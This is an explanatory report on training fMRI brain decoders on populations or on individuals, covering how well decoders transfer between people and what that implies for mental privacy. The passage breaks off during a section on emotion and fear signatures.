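# Training brain decoders on populations or on individuals: what transfers between people in fMRI, and what it means for privacy

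## What does it mean to read a mental state from fMRI, and who can the decoder be trained on?

A brain decoder is a model that infers what a person perceives, thinks or feels from a recording of their brain activity. Neuroscientists use decoders to study how the brain represents the world, and doctors have used them to communicate with patients who cannot respond in any other way. Every decoder must be trained on brain scans, but these can come from people other than the person it is later used on. This matters for privacy because a decoder that is trained on strangers and works on anyone could read a person's mental states without their help in training it, while one that needs many hours of that person's own scans could not be built without their cooperation.

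### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in one area work harder, the blood vessels usually deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Oxygen changes blood's magnetic properties, so the surplus slightly raises the scanner's signal. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* reports a rise of 0.5 to 1.5% in most brain areas and up to 5% in the primary visual cortex, which is small compared with the noise.

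The signal also lags behind the stimulus. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016), it usually peaks about 5 to 6 seconds after a stimulus, returns to baseline at about 12 seconds, dips slightly below it, and settles only after 25 to 30 seconds. Somebody watching a film sees a new shot long before the response to the last one has faded, so the scanner records the sum of overlapping responses. A decoder therefore has to pair each stimulus with signal from several seconds later and cope with traces of the stimuli just before it.

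An fMRI recording is divided into voxels, small cubes of brain volume that each have one signal value per time point. In a good scan, a voxel is about two millimetres on each side and still contains a great many nerve cells.

Researchers dispute how faithfully this signal follows brain activity. The Technical University of Munich's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025) describes an experiment in which a stronger signal went with lower oxygen use in around 40% of cases. But the oxygen estimates were too noisy to show whether oxygen use rose or fell in about three-quarters of the voxels that responded to the task. This dispute matters more for mapping the brain than for decoding, because a decoder only needs the signal to change in a repeatable way when the mental state changes, whatever the underlying physiology.

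### How a decoder is fitted and tested

Wegrzyn, Aust and colleagues (2018), in *Thought experiment*, carried out the whole procedure with a single volunteer, a 25-year-old psychology student. He lay in the scanner with his eyes closed and, after each spoken cue, spent 30 seconds on one of five tasks: finding words in a category, imagining a sport, imagining a walk through a familiar place, picturing faces, or resting. He completed 75 of these 30-second blocks, in three runs of 25.

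The first two runs, about 25 minutes of scanning, were the training data. The researchers averaged the blocks for each state into a map of roughly 230,000 voxels, compared a new block with the five maps, and gave it the label of the map it correlated with best. With maps from one run and blocks from the other, they labeled 72% of the blocks correctly, compared with 20% by chance. When they kept only the 1 to 3% most active voxels for each state, accuracy rose to as much as 92%.

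The second figure is a little suspect on its own because it comes from the best of the many settings they tried. With so many voxels and only 50 blocks, some setting is bound to do well by luck. The third run guarded against this. One author shuffled its 25 blocks and kept the true labels secret while four groups of students wrote down their predictions. Three of the four groups got 23 of the 25 blocks right. Data not used in the fitting, like these blocks, are called held-out data, and a decoder's score means little unless it is measured on them.

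An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting brain activity from the stimulus. To decode with it, researchers predict the activity that each of several candidate stimuli would evoke, then pick the candidate whose prediction is closest to the recording.

### Three kinds of readout

"Reading a mental state" covers tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is classification, which assigns a scan to one of a short list of broad states. Wegrzyn and colleagues used five, and picking one of five equally likely options takes about 2.3 bits of information. The task quickly gets harder as the question becomes more specific. In the same study, the students also had to guess the content of each block (which sport, which place), and the best result was 10 correct out of the 20 blocks that had any content.

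In retrieval, the decoder has to pick the stimulus a person saw out of a set of candidates. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) built such a decoder in *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects*. They passed every candidate image through CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to pictures with similar content. They then trained a network to turn a brain scan into a list of the same form. At test time, the decoder picks the candidate whose list is closest to the one computed from the scan. Identifying the right image among 100 candidates takes about 6.6 bits of information, and the candidates may differ only in small ways.

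In reconstruction, the decoder has no candidates to choose from, so it must produce the image itself, or text that matches what the person heard or thought. For images, the usual method is to feed numbers computed from the scan into an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. Judging the result by eye can be misleading, because a generator can make sharp, plausible pictures from very little information, and their detail may come entirely from its training on photographs.

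Researchers therefore score reconstructions, like retrievals, by comparison. Suppose a volunteer looked at a photograph of a giraffe. In two-way identification, the trial counts as correct if the decoder's output resembles the giraffe photograph more than it resembles one wrong photograph, say of a pizza. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In top-1 retrieval, researchers compare the output with all the candidate photographs at once, and the trial counts as correct only if the giraffe photograph is the best match. With 100 candidates, guessing would be right 1% of the time.

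The two scores are easily confused, and two-way identification sounds much better than it is. A decoder that scores 90% on it ranks a wrong photograph above the true one in a tenth of comparisons, so among 99 wrong photographs, about ten will on average rank above the true one. Such a decoder has detected something real about the picture, perhaps that it showed an animal outdoors, but may still rarely identify the exact photograph.

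### Four ways to train, for one target person

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which photographs a woman called Ines is looking at. She is the target person, and the source people are those whose scans trained the decoder before it was used on her.

A population-trained decoder is trained on pooled data from many source people. Ines provides no data in advance. When she is scanned, software fits her brain to a standard template so that her voxels roughly line up with everyone else's, and the decoder runs on the scan that somebody wants to read. Using a decoder without training data from the person being scanned is called zero-shot use.

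A subgroup-trained model learns from people who resemble Ines in some way, and what she must provide depends on the kind of resemblance. For sex or age, she only needs to fill in a line on a form. Kong and colleagues also ranked people by how similarly their brains responded to the same film frames. For that kind of match, Ines would need to watch those frames in the scanner before anyone could choose her group.

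An individual-trained model learns from Ines alone, so she has to supply all the training data. The laboratory also has to label her scans with what she was looking at or thinking about at each moment, so she has to do as she is asked. How much scanning this takes depends on the readout. The student in Bielefeld gave 25 minutes, which was enough to tell five broad states apart. Image decoders trained on one person have typically used dozens of hours.

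The remaining option is to pre-train the decoder on source people and then fine-tune it on Ines, which means adjusting the trained model with a small amount of her labelled data. This is a form of transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned from some people or tasks on others, and it is called few-shot use when the new data are few. Kong and colleagues cite the image decoder MindEye2, whose developers pre-trained it on seven people and then reached similar performance on another person with a fortieth of the usual data. Ines would still have to cooperate, but only for about an hour.

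A decoder trained on many people may still need data from a new person before it can work on them. In *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) trained one model on electrical and magnetic brain recordings from 15 people, but added a short learned code for each person. Kong and colleagues point out that most image decoders trained on several people have a separate input stage for each person. Using either kind of model on Ines would require data from her to fit her code or input stage.

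### Two datasets

Much of the research on images and mental states rests on two public collections of scans with opposite designs. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues present the Natural Scenes Dataset in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in 30 to 40 sessions over a year. Each person had about 35.5 hours of fMRI on a 7-tesla scanner, which has more than twice the field strength of the common 3-tesla machine. The plan was for everyone to see the same 1,000 photographs, with the rest different for each person. Not everyone finished, and according to *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, all eight people saw only 515 of the shared photographs all three planned times. Researchers can use the shared photographs to match two brains by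 their responses to the same images.

These are about as good as fMRI data get, and the eight people are not typical volunteers. Allen and colleagues scanned 14 candidates and kept the eight who ranked highest on signal quality, performance and how still they lay. Even so, after averaging over the repeats of each photograph, only 36% of the variation in a typical visual voxel's responses came from the photographs. The rest was noise, which no decoder can use.

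The Human Connectome Project focused on scanning many people. It set out to recruit 1,200 healthy adults aged 22 to 35, in families of twins and other siblings, and ended with 3-tesla scans of about 1,100 (Elam, Glasser and colleagues, 2021, *The Human Connectome Project*). Each person gave a little under two hours of fMRI, with an hour at rest and the remainder on seven short tasks such as moving parts of the body or holding things in memory (*Test–retest reliability and predictive utility of a macroscale principal functional connectivity gradient*). The tasks make the dataset well suited to testing classifiers of broad states. A smaller group of 184 people also had 7-tesla scans, during which most of them watched films.

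Kong and colleagues turned the film scans of 177 of these people into image data by taking one frame per second, which gave 3,127 frames, or about 52 minutes, per person. That is about 150 hours of scanning in total. The Natural Scenes Dataset has a total of the same order, about 280 hours, but it comes from only a few people, each scanned for much longer.

### New trials or a new person

Papers do not always make clear which of two tests produced a decoder's main result. A seen-person test uses new trials from people whose other trials helped train the decoder, while an unseen-person test uses data from someone who was absent from all earlier training. Only the unseen-person test shows whether a decoder transfers between people, and only it bears on whether a model trained on others could read someone who never contributed data to it.

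Kong and colleagues tested a model both on people it was trained on and on people it wasn't. They trained it on 167 people, left out another ten, and tested everyone on the same 100 held-out frames. Top-1 retrieval accuracy was 82% for the people in the training group and 45% for the ten left out, where chance was 1%. When they trained the model on only one person, it reached 79% on that person and 2% on the ten left out.

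So a good deal carries over between people, though much is lost, and the exact size of the gap is less certain. The researchers chose the test frames at random from continuous films and averaged the brain signal over the four seconds after each frame, so neighbouring frames share most of their signal. For people in the training group, nearly every test recording overlaps with recordings the model trained on, which probably raises the 82%. The outsiders' recordings have no such overlap, but the 45% is still a result for films the model had trained on, because it had learned from other people's responses to almost the same pictures a second earlier or later.

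Family ties also complicate the split between training and held-out participants. Elam and colleagues report that the project planned its 7-tesla group as 100 pairs of same-sex twins. Splitting by person alone can put one twin in the training group and the other in the held-out group. If twins' brains respond more alike than strangers' do, the held-out twin is less new to the model than an unrelated person would be.

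On the Natural Scenes Dataset, the same approach failed on new people. Kong and colleagues trained on six of the eight people and, using the visual areas alone, got 83% and 69% on new trials from two of the six. On the two people left out they got 1% with 300 candidates, where chance was a third of a percent. They attribute the failure to the small number of people, and their film data fit that explanation, since training on two people there gave 2%. But the two people left out also saw photographs that had no near-copies in the training data, so the number of people was not the only difference between the experiments.

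## Why does it matter whose brains a decoder learns from?

When a laboratory uses a population-trained decoder on Ines, it assumes that a pattern of activity means the same thing in her brain as in the brains the decoder was trained on. This is only partly true. A decoder trained on Ines alone avoids that assumption but has to learn everything from her own scans, which are few and noisy. Which decoder makes larger errors depends on how much people differ and how long Ines is willing to stay in the scanner.

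### How responses differ

Brains differ in shape, and standard software corrects for much of this by stretching each brain until its folds match a template. This aligns functional areas less well, because they differ in size and, as *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions* points out, often do not follow the folds. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* measured V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, in 29 people. The part of V1 that serves central vision ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres, while the cortex as a whole varied by only 50%. The smallest V1 still held a complete but compressed map of its half of the visual field, so each voxel there covers more of the picture. In the 24 people studied in *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision*,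 V1 varied about twofold in size, and some maps in the parietal and frontal cortex varied more than eightfold.

Functional areas also differ in position. *Large-scale Probabilistic Functional Modes from resting state fMRI* describes such mismatches as perhaps the biggest observable difference between people. The software may fail to line up areas that it could have lined up, or the areas may be arranged differently, which stretching cannot correct. Brain surgeons keep some patients awake during tumour operations and stimulate the cortex to locate particular functions, because an atlas is not reliable enough. *Inter-individual alignment of multimodal brain networks with anatomical constraints* cites this practice as evidence of how much people vary.

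Because fMRI measures blood oxygen, two people's signals can differ even where their nerve cells respond alike. *Bayesian multi-task learning for decoding multi-subject neuroimaging data* (Marquand, Brammer and colleagues, 2014) lists the timing and shape of the blood response among the main differences between people.

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022) write in *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data* that the areas that respond to faces, bodies and places lie in fairly consistent positions, while the areas for written words vary more and depend more on what a person has learned. People may also carry out the same instruction in different ways. If two volunteers are asked to imagine playing tennis, one may picture the court and the other may imagine the feel of swinging the racket, so the decoder gets two different patterns with the same label.

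Even one person's response to the same photograph changes from trial to trial. In *The Pictorial Cortex*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to shifts in attention and mental state, adaptation to repeated stimuli, slow drift in the baseline signal and measurement noise. Averaging over more scans of Ines removes much of this variation, but adding scans of strangers doesn't reduce the difference between her and the average stranger.

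Huo and colleagues show how much unprocessed data differ between people. They plotted two people's responses to the same images so that similar responses lay close together. The points clustered by person, with one person's responses to two different pictures more alike than two people's responses to the same picture. This doesn't necessarily make decoding hard, because a constant difference between the two brains, such as a stronger signal in one region, would be enough to separate the clusters even if both brains changed in similar ways from picture to picture. In the space that the researchers' own decoder learned, responses to the same image did lie close together.

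### What people have in common

Much of the brain's response to a stimulus is shared between people. In *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision* (2016), people watched the same film, and their responses were significantly similar at 82% of locations in the visual cortex. An encoding model trained on one person could predict another's responses, though less accurately. Decoders for simple visual features did almost as well on another person as on the person they were trained on.

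The large-scale layout of the visual system is also much the same in everyone. V1 lies along a deep groove at the back of the brain, and *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* also links areas for faces and places to particular grooves. A template can predict the maps in V1 and its neighbours V2 and V3 reasonably well, though *Variability of visual field maps in human early extrastriate cortex* reports that some people's maps differ from the standard layout.

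Brain responses are less alike at a finer scale. *See Through Their Minds* (2024) places individual differences mainly in the finer patterns of response to images. Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues, in *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment*, describe the same for language, where brains match coarsely but differ in fine detail. How much Ines differs from other people therefore depends on what the laboratory wants to decode. Telling faces from landscapes may only require knowing which large area is active, while telling one face from another probably depends on fine patterns within an area.

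Other people's scans can predict the overall response of a brain area better than the person's own scans do. Gu and colleagues tried to predict a visual area's overall response to a photograph that the person had seen three times. The average response of the other people in the Natural Scenes Dataset predicted it better than the average of two of the person's own responses predicted the third. The comparison favours the other people, since averaging over more scans removes more noise, but a laboratory with few scans of Ines and many of other people is in the same position.

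### The trade-off in numbers

In a toy model of this choice, a decoder has a single weight, the number by which it multiplies one voxel's signal. Ines's true weight is the population mean plus a personal deviation, and these deviations have variance T across people. If the laboratory estimates her weight from n hours of her own scans, the expected squared error is S/n, where S is its value after one hour. We assume for now that the laboratory knows the population mean exactly.

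The population model uses the mean as Ines's weight, so its expected squared error is T, however long she has been in the scanner. The individual model uses only her own estimate and has error S/n. The laboratory can also mix the two, giving her own estimate a share a and the mean a share 1 − a. The error is then a²S/n + (1 − a)²T. It is smallest when a = T/(T + S/n), where it equals

1/(n/S + 1/T).

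With T = 1 and S = 20, the errors are:

| Hours of Ines's data | Population model | Individual model | Best mixture | Share of her own data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 67% |

The population and individual models have equal error when T = S/n, which happens after S/T hours, here 20. The mixture's error can also be written as S/(n + S/T), the error of an individual model with S/T extra hours of data. Knowing the population mean therefore reduces error as much as scanning Ines for another 20 hours.

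Suppose the laboratory finds a subgroup of people who resemble Ines, and that weights vary only half as much around the subgroup's mean, so that T = 0.5. The break-even point, where an estimate from her own scans is as accurate as the mean, moves from 20 hours to 40. With one hour of her own data, the best mixture has an error of 0.49 instead of 0.95, so a well-chosen subgroup reduces the need for Ines's own data.

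Statisticians call the mixture partial pooling. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, contrast it with complete pooling, which treats every group as identical, and no pooling, which treats every group separately. One of their examples uses trials in eight schools of coaching for an American college admission test. One school's trial showed a gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15, while most of the other schools showed much smaller gains. Partial pooling reduced that school's estimate to 11 points. The method relies more on the other schools when a school's own result is noisier.

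The mixture is better than both pure models at every n, but its error is never less than half that of the better one. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied a more general case, in which many data holders each want a model suited to their own data. They proved that, for a broad class of problems, either one shared model or entirely separate models achieve the best possible rate of error. The shared model does so when the differences between data holders are small compared with one divided by the amount of data each holds, which is the toy model's break-even condition in another form. But the theorem holds only up to constant factors, so it doesn't capture the halving that a mixture can achieve. That halving matters a great deal to a person in a scanner, because at 20 hours the individual model would need another 20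 to match the mixture.

### What the toy model leaves out

A laboratory can only estimate the population mean. With seven source people and 40 hours of data from each, the estimate has an error of (1 + 0.5)/7, or about 0.21, which raises the population model's error on Ines from 1 to 1.21.

T and S are not fixed either. T falls if researchers align the brains better before pooling the data. S varies from person to person, because some people lie stiller or have clearer signals. If Ines's responses drift between sessions, the error of a decoder trained on her data will at some point stop falling as S/n, however long she is scanned. A smaller error in the weights also does not translate directly into accuracy, because a classifier with five options may still be accurate despite errors that would ruin a reconstruction.

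The most important omission is that a real decoder has thousands of weights or more, and these do not all vary independently from person to person. If the area that responds to faces lies a centimetre further forward in Ines's brain, many weights change together. Averaging over people whose face areas lie in different places gives a blurred map that fits none of them well.

Jayaram, Alamgir and colleagues (2015), in *Transfer Learning in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, address this for decoders of EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They assume that each person's full set of decoder weights comes from a shared bell-shaped distribution, and they estimate its mean and how the weights tend to vary together. The mean alone can serve as a decoder for a new user. Once data from that user arrive, the method adjusts the weights to fit them, with a penalty for moving away from the mean.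 The penalty is smaller for changes that resemble common differences between people, so the source people's data provide information about how brains vary as well as about the average brain.

Results for image decoders suggest that this extra information matters. Pre-training cut the data that MindEye2 needed from a new person from about 40 hours to one. In the toy model, this could happen only if the population mean were worth 39 hours of the new person's data, in which case a decoder with no data from that person should do almost as well. Kong and colleagues tested a different decoder on unseen people from the same dataset, and it performed barely above chance. Pre-training must therefore supply something more useful than an average set of weights. It can teach a network how to turn brain activity into a description of an image, so that an hour of new data is enough to learn how to map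 another person's voxels to the network's inputs.

### Can a pooled network learn the differences unaided?

Neural networks are flexible, so one trained on everyone's scans might learn to handle individual differences without any part reserved for each person. Geenjaar and Calhoun (2025) tested this with a simulation in *Mapping minds not averages*. Their data were 1,000 points on a plane that form two interlocking half-moons, and the task was to identify which moon each point belonged to. They made 100 artificial "subjects", each a copy of the whole figure rotated by a random angle.

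A single network trained on all 100 subjects could not solve the task with any of the 24 settings the researchers tried. When they gave each subject a separate first layer, the same kind of network was almost perfect. The single network failed because, after the rotations, a point in a given position belongs to one moon for some subjects and to the other moon for the rest. No network, however flexible, can classify such a point correctly for every subject from its position alone.

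Unlike the simulated data, real scans contain plenty of information about whose brain they come from, as Huo and colleagues' clusters show. A network trained on enough people could in principle identify the kind of brain a scan comes from and adjust its decoding to suit. Kong and colleagues' film decoder had no separate part for each person, yet its accuracy on unseen people rose steeply as the training group grew. So the simulation is a worst case, and pooled networks can learn to handle some of the variation between people.

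Networks without person-specific parts still do worse than networks with them, at least with small groups. Geenjaar and Calhoun compared the two designs using fMRI from 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock* and 16 who listened to an audio version of *Forrest Gump*. They used the first half of the recordings to train networks to compress each scan into a few numbers and rebuild it. On the second half, they tested how well they could identify facts about the story from the compressed scans, such as whether a scene was indoors or whether music was playing. Networks with person-specific parts did better in almost every comparison, usually by a significant margin. The test recordings came from people in the training group, so the result does not show how well either design works on new people.

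Giving each person a separate layer requires many parameters. For the 16 *Forrest Gump* listeners, with 441,100 voxels each, the separate layers would have needed about 3.6 billion, too many to train on the whole brain. Geenjaar and Calhoun's alternative, the decomposed model, uses one set of spatial patterns for everybody and gives each person a few hundred numbers that set how strongly each pattern counts. It needed 226 million parameters, compared with 225 million for a fully shared network. However, the model can only describe Ines as a reweighting of the shared patterns, so it can't represent any functional area of hers that lies outside all of them.

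### What person-specific parts add

Marquand and colleagues compared pooled, individual and partially pooled decoders. They used fMRI from 18 people who each spent about an hour on an attention task, in which an arrow pointed to the place where a drawing would probably appear. For each of 66 pairs of conditions, the classifier had to tell which one a scan came from. Pooled classifiers did about as well as individual ones. Partial pooling, which gave each person their own classifier but made the classifiers as similar as the data justified, did best. In the toy model, mixing helps most near the break-even point, and an hour of data was close to that point for these tasks. Partial pooling also worked better than simple pooling on people left out of training. It was more accurate for 89% of the pairs, with an average gain of 3.8 percentage points in those pairs.

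Encoding models also benefit from other people's data. In *A shared neural encoding model for the prediction of subject-specific fMRI response* (2020), Khosla, Ngo and colleagues trained one network on several people's film-watching scans from the Human Connectome Project, while allowing for individual differences. It predicted each person's responses significantly better than a model trained on that person alone. In *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025), a model pre-trained on three people and adapted to a fourth did better than one trained from scratch, whether the fourth person had seen 20, 200 or 800 images.

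Csaky's pooled model of magnetic recordings improved accuracy for people whose own decoders were poor and usually reduced it for those whose own decoders were good. We would expect this from the toy model, because people with clear signals have a small S and reach the break-even point sooner, so other people's data help them less. When Csaky fine-tuned the pooled model on each person separately, accuracy rose for all 15 people.

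Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, found that more data per person steadily improved image decoding, while more people added little. In two 3-tesla fMRI datasets, adding people even lowered performance, although the network had a separate input layer for each person. But these datasets had only three people each, with 14 to 19 hours of recordings per person. Data from two other people give a poor estimate of the population, and such an estimate is less useful when the decoder already has that much data from the person being decoded.

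A model can also predict a person's responses accurately on average while missing what makes them distinctive. Gu and colleagues built encoding models for eight people, each trained on at least 20,000 responses to images. They then predicted each person's responses without using that person's data, by averaging the predictions of the other seven models. This average was about as accurate as the person's own model, and more accurate than a model trained on 300 of the person's own responses, roughly an hour of scanning. But the averages for different people were almost identical, so they captured almost none of the differences between people. The researchers also fitted a weighted mix of the other seven models to a small amount of the person's data. The mix was as accurate as the simple average and recovered some of these differences, though fewer than a model trained only on the person's own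 small dataset. All these predictions were for whole visual areas, where people are most alike, and the simple average would probably do worse on fine patterns.

The person-specific parts of a model can be fitted with little data. Geenjaar and Calhoun trained their decomposed model on resting scans, in which people have no task to do, from 294 people with and without schizophrenia. They then froze the shared parts and fitted only the person-specific ones for 74 new people. With a single brain volume from a new person, the model could rebuild the rest of that person's scans better than a fully shared network could. Rebuilding scans is much easier than decoding what someone sees or thinks.

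The personal numbers also contained medical information. Using only these numbers, a classifier distinguished patients from healthy volunteers in the training group with 79% accuracy, although the model that produced the numbers was trained without diagnoses. All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, so the numbers may partly reflect medication rather than the illness.

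## How well do classifiers trained on other people recognise broad mental states?

Suppose Ines is lying in the scanner with her eyes closed, either counting backwards or remembering a holiday, and researchers want to know which. These states are among the easiest to tell apart, so a decoder trained only on strangers has its best chance here. To test such a decoder, researchers usually train it on everyone in the study except one person, try it on that person, and repeat until each person has been left out once. Many also train individual decoders to see how much accuracy they lose by using strangers' scans.

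### Objects and tasks

Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008), in *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, scanned 12 people while they looked at line drawings of five tools and five dwellings. Each drawing appeared six times, and each time participants thought about properties they had chosen for it in advance, such as "cold", "knights" and "stone" for a castle. Classifiers trained on a person's own scans distinguished tools from dwellings with a mean accuracy of 87% (chance was 50%). Classifiers trained on the other 11 people reached 82%, and did reliably better than chance for 10 of the 12 participants.

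Single objects were harder to identify. The classifier ranked all ten objects from most to least likely, and its score reflected how high it placed the correct one, with 1 meaning always first and 0.5 meaning chance. When trained on a person's own data, it had a mean score of 0.78 and gave reliable results for 11 of the 12 people. When trained on other people's data, it gave reliable results for only eight, and the best score was 0.81. Nobody coordinated the participants' lists of properties, so part of the drop may come from differences in what people thought about rather than in how their brains are organised.

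For a few participants, classifiers trained on other people's data did better than classifiers trained on their own. These participants all had low scores with their own data, probably because their responses varied too much from one presentation to the next (a large S in the toy model).

Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, tested whether a classifier could tell which task a new person was performing. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Slides from the Poldrack Lab show that the data came from 130 people and eight tasks, including reading, rhyming and holding things in memory. Information about the task was spread widely across the brain. A classifier restricted to voxels that became more active during the tasks still scored 75%, and one restricted to voxels that became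 less active scored 51%.

The same slides describe a larger test with 26 tasks, in which accuracy fell to 47%, still far above the roughly 4% expected by chance if all the tasks were equally common. But the 482 images came from 338 people, so most people had done only one task. Each task therefore had a mostly separate group of participants, and a classifier could gain some accuracy from differences between the groups or in how they were scanned.

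Brain maps of this kind do differ enough between people to identify many of them. *Toward open sharing of task-based fMRI data* reports that a classifier trained on one run from each of 337 people could name the person behind a map from a second run, available for 317 of them, 67% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. Recognising the task can explain little of this accuracy, because many people performed each task. Maps can thus be similar enough across people to reveal the task while still identifying who performed it.

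*Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (Menuet, Meudec and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to tens of thousands of publicly shared brain maps. Its networks could label the mental processes involved in studies they had not been trained on. But such maps summarise many scans, so they are much less noisy than the few seconds of signal a laboratory would have for following Ines's thoughts as they changed.

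### Momentary states

Reichert, Fendrich and colleagues (2014), in *Online tracking of the contents of conscious perception using real-time fMRI*, decoded changes in perception while the picture stayed the same. Their volunteers watched a looped outline figure that appeared to move back and forth behind a narrow slit. Their perception switched spontaneously between short line segments jumping up and down and a whole figure gliding sideways, and they held down a button to report which one they saw.

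Most errors fell close to the flips, where the slow blood response mixes the two states. Away from the flips, classifiers trained on the person's own scans were right 84.8% of the time in a first group of 15 people and 87.0% in a second group of ten. Population classifiers were right 78.1% and 79.4% of the time, with chance at 50%. When the scans around the flips were included, accuracy fell to 68% and 73% for the population classifiers and to 79% and 83% for the individual ones. The population classifiers did better than chance for all but one person.

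The comparison for the second group probably understates the advantage of individual training, because the individual classifiers ran live and started from only 14 minutes of training data. A later reanalysis of the same scans with better settings raised individual accuracy to 88.8%, even with the flips included.

*Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns* (Nawa and Ando, 2014) tested a situation closer to that of Ines with her eyes closed. Eleven people spent 32 seconds at a time counting down from 100, recalling happy events from their own lives, or recalling sad ones. The classifier had to choose between two of these states using a single two-second scan. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other classifiers that chose between two states. The last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remained when the training data came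 from other people.

| Study | States | People | Own scans | Other people's scans | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkareva and colleagues | Tool or dwelling | 12 | 87% | 82% | 86% |
| Reichert and colleagues, first group, away from flips | Lines or whole figure | 15 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 81% |
| Reichert and colleagues, second group, away from flips | Lines or whole figure | 10 | 87.0% | 79.4% | 79% |
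| Nawa and Ando | Counting or sad memory | 11 | 82.0% | 70.0% | 63% |
| Nawa and Ando | Counting or happy memory | 11 | 79.4% | 68.4% | 63% |
| Nawa and Ando | Sad or happy memory | 11 | 65.1% | 52.1% | 14% |

Even classifiers trained on a person's own data failed to tell the two kinds of memory apart for five of the 11 people. This difficulty alone does not explain the last row. If the classifier trained on other people had kept 63% of its accuracy above chance, as it did when one of the states was counting, it would have scored about 59%. It scored 52%, which was no better than chance.

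Accuracy on a single two-second scan also understates what a laboratory could learn from a longer recording. *Retrieving Binary Answers Using Whole-Brain Activity Pattern Classification* (Nawa and Ando, 2015), a follow-up study, used a separate classifier for each of five volunteers. They listened to statements such as "Your age is an even number", then spent 24 seconds counting down if the statement was true or recalling happy events if it was false. Single scans gave the right answer 74 to 81% of the time. A majority vote over 11 scans got between 5.0 and 5.8 of every six answers right, depending on the volunteer, even though the training data came from another day.

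Voting across scans would presumably help a population classifier too, but perhaps less. It works best when errors are independent, and a classifier that mislabels one scan because Ines's brain differs from the training group is likely to mislabel the next for the same reason.

### One person's classifier on other people

These comparisons mix two effects, because the population classifier learns from brains unlike the target person's but also has many times more data than the individual one. Porter, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *Masked features of task states found in individual brain networks* by training each classifier on one person and testing it both on new data from that person and on other people. The training data are the same in both tests, so any difference comes from the change of person.

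One study used "precision" fMRI, in which a few people are each scanned extensively. Classifiers were trained to distinguish five varied task states from functional network data, which describe how activity in different brain areas rises and falls together. Classifiers trained on one person worked on others, but were significantly more accurate on the person they were trained on. This pattern held across different types of model, people, tasks and subsets of the network data, even when the conditions were very similar. It also appeared in a second, independent dataset.

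Even a classifier trained on one person transferred to other people to some extent. Kong and colleagues' image decoder almost always failed on new people when it was trained on one person, but telling five tasks apart requires a much less exact match between two brains than decoding images does.

*Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton and colleagues, 2018) offers a likely explanation for the loss of accuracy. It found that most of the variation in people's brain networks came from features common to the group and from stable features of the individual. The task had only a modest effect, which largely differed from person to person. A classifier trained on one person therefore learns both a change that most people show during a task and a change peculiar to that person, and only the shared change helps it classify someone else's mental state.

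Group analyses can hide personal patterns of this kind. In *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024) had 50 people make visual judgements and decoded the speed and confidence of each response. When they modelled each person separately, they could decode both from areas across the whole cortex, whereas group-level analyses had pointed to a limited set of areas. Robust individual results took several hundred trials per person, so only a laboratory with a cooperative volunteer can obtain these patterns.

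### Signatures of emotion

Research on emotion and pain relies heavily on population-trained models called signatures. A signature is a fixed map with one weight for each voxel. To get a single score for how bad Ines feels, for example, a laboratory multiplies each voxel's signal by its weight and adds up the results. This requires no training data from her. CANlab's online gallery, *Neuromarkers*, offers signatures for anyone to download, and each has worked on at least one group of people outside its training data.

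A population model predicted negative emotion better than models trained on individuals. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) predicted how negative people felt about each picture they saw, then correlated the predictions with the people's actual ratings (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Across 121 people, the correlation averaged 0.66 for the population model and 0.54 for models trained on each person's own trials.

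The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data, since the signature was trained on many more trials than any individual map. The maps support this explanation. Individual maps resembled the signature only slightly, with an average correlation of 0.11, but the average of all the individual maps correlated with it at 0.37, so much of what made the individual maps look different was probably noise. With many hours of scans from each person, individual maps might well do better than the signature.

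A decoder of fear gave a similar result. In *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) trained the decoder on 31 people who were highly afraid of at least one animal. The participants rated their fear of 30 kinds of animal, then saw thousands of pictures in a one-hour session. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that the decoder scores a more frightening case higher than a less frightening one, with chance at 0.5.

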